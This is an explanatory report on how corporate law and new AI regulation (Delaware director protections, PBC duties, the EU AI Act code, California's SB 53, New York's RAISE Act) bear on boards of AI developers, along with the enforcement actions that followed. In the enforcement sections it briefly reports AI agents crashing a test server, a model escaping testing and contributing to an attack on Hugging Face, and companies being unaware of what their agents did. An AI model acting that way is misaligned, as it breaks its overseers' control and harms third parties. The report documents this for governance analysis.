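Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, officers, employees and board committees. The same protection covers good-faith reliance on outside advisers if the company chose the adviser with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe that the subject is within the adviser's expertise.

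The protection has limits. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, who had approved its sale at a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute talk from the chief executive and had not read the agreement. The court found that the talk was not the kind of report directors are protected for relying on, since the chief executive knew little about how the price was set. Directors also lose the protection if they did not rely on the expert, or if a problem was so obvious that failing to consider it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said.

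This rule could encourage directors to defer to staff, because a director who accepts a reassuring test report is legally safe. Asking who disagreed with the report may reveal a serious problem, which then goes into the minutes as a red flag that the board has to deal with, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that directors not ask.

But the law does not punish directors for challenging staff. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision that informed directors made without a conflict of interest, so a board that delays a launch against its engineers' advice is about as safe from liability as one that accepts the advice. Section 141(e) also protects a board that relies on an adviser it hired itself, so directors lose no legal protection by seeking a second opinion. The section's conditions also suggest useful questions. If the head of testing is a machine-learning researcher and the report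 is about pathogens, a director could reasonably ask whether the subject is within that person's expertise.

Expert directors may get less protection than their colleagues. In 2004 a Delaware judge held a director of Emerging Communications liable for approving an unfair buyout price, largely because his experience in telecoms finance meant he should have known the price was unfair. Several directors without that background were not held liable. On this reasoning, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would take a bigger legal risk than the bankers on their boards if they accepted a flawed safety test. That gives them a good reason to ask questions, but it might discourage other researchers from joining a board.

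### What PBC status adds

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit. If the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, courts will accept the balance they choose unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it.

The people the company is supposed to benefit cannot sue over that balance. Under the statute, directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit, and only shareholders can bring such a case. Those shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 in November. At that price, about 18,000 shares would be enough, so a small investment fund could sue. OpenAI Group is not listed, so at its October 2025 value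 of about $500 billion, shareholders would have needed about $10 billion of stock between them to sue.

Shareholders who qualify to sue may not want directors to be more cautious. They could argue that directors neglected the public benefit by releasing a dangerous model, but they could also argue that holding back a safe model neglected investors.

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires directors to consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, without balancing it against other interests. This clause is in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation and relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a certificate to change how a board exercises its powers. The clause gives directors a strong defence against investors who complain that a delay cost them money.

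The clause is less useful to someone who thinks the directors approved a model too quickly. The Foundation could replace them, and California's attorney general could ask a court in San Francisco to enforce the memorandum, but members of the public gain no right to sue. Motives are also hard to prove. Not For Private Gain asks whether OpenAI considered only its mission when it resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July 2026, three days after agents had crashed one of its servers. The company could answer that it thought the repair was good enough, and a court would need evidence that commercial pressure had influenced the decision.

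### Rules written for AI developers

Three newer sets of rules deal with AI developers directly, and they differ in how much they ask of boards.

| Rules | What they require of internal governance | Status in early December 2026 | Who enforces them | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The code asks for board-level risk oversight, adequate resources and a healthy risk culture | The code is voluntary; enforcement of the act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of annual sales |
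| California's SB 53 | A published framework that describes the company's internal governance practices | In force since 1 January 2026 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework similar to California's | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | New York's attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

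The EU code is the most detailed. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it and so committed to follow it as a way of complying with the act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume is good enough. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees the risks. Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates, and at least one other executive, who runs neither research nor products, monitors how well they do it. Someone such as a head of internal audit then tells the board whether the arrangement is adequate.

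OpenAI may have trouble meeting one of these conditions. Under the code, the executive who monitors risk should have no responsibility for research, but since the summer of 2026 OpenAI's safety teams have reported to a vice-president of research and safety. OpenAI may have given the monitoring job to someone else, or it may comply in some other way. A director doesn't need to know anything about AI to ask who holds that job.

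The code also requires the company's leaders to oversee whether people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. That would cover a promise like the one OpenAI made to its Superalignment team. The code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as pay that does not reward excessive risk-taking and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These are only examples, so a company with poor survey results could point to something else. Its governance provisions do not require any director to have technical training.

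SB 53 leaves much more to the company. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a safety framework that includes a description of its "internal governance practices". It must follow the framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. The law does not require the board to approve or read the framework, though under a separate provision the developer must give directors its staff's reports of serious risks every quarter. According to the law firm Steptoe, the only private citizens who can sue under the law are whistleblowers who suffer retaliation.

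A law that holds companies to their own commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the older Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to stopping further development if a model reaches the critical level in certain areas, and to working with outside evaluators. The newer one leaves out the first commitment and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. It also applies largely to models OpenAI releases to others, although SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use as well.

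Directors who want SB 53 to strengthen their position should compare the two documents line by line. The company can be fined if managers break a promise in the newer framework, but it is mainly up to the board to enforce promises that appear only in the older one.

### Enforcement so far

Musk v. Altman came closest to getting a jury to rule on the conduct of OpenAI's leaders. In May 2026, however, the advisory jury found that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge agreed, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission. The trial also made public sworn testimony about what the board knew, which may matter more than the result.

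California's inquiry has gone further. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other incidents and risks, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The state later complained that it had received mainly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and on 16 November it sued.

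California Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity whose committee oversees safety. The complaint does not name any director. Its title page cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53, although the unfair-competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The Associated Press reported that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so.

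If California wins, the ruling would establish that OpenAI had broken the law, which could help shareholders who want to sue the directors. A court order could also change how the company oversees its tests. Both are a long way off, and a settlement might leave the facts unresolved.

Fifteen states have separately demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and Altman over harm from ChatGPT, such as encouragement of self-harm, alleging that they disregarded experts' warnings and put speed ahead of users' safety. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that a House committee is investigating Altman's personal business interests. Directors are more familiar with this kind of problem than with a misbehaving model, and lawyers and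 bankers are well qualified to deal with it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on 14 October. It wants records about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the investigation had been under way for months, but that the agency has not said whether it has found violations. Since a Supreme Court decision in June, the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development. The inquiry may therefore last only as long as the White House wants it to.

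In Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. By early November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specifically how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. The code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that is slow to recognise a breach can therefore report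 it more than five days after it happened and still meet the deadline.

The EU could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The companies might argue that the act covers models on the market but not models in testing, and some legal experts agree. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the act does apply once a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. If the courts reject the official's interpretation, the EU would have little power over the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

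### Do the enforcers understand the technology?

Regulators also have an information gap, which they are trying to close in different ways. The AI Office has gone furthest. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter praised the office's technical hires, but said in 2025 that its safety unit needed to grow to 100 people. They also wanted it to pay more and recruit faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. A scientific panel that includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also advises the office.

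The FTC set up an Office of Technology in 2023 so engineers could work alongside its lawyers. California's attorney general is building in-house expertise through a new AI programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. He can also hire outside experts at the OpenAI Foundation's expense, but only to review certain major transactions, such as a change of control, not to examine a model.

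Delaware's judges have no technical staff and rely on the evidence each side presents. This works for a duty of oversight that is mostly about procedure, because a judge can read the minutes to see whether a board ever discussed safety. It would work much less well for a stricter duty. If a court had to decide whether 300 test runs without a failure were enough to justify a release, it would have to choose between the two sides' experts, much as a non-expert board does.
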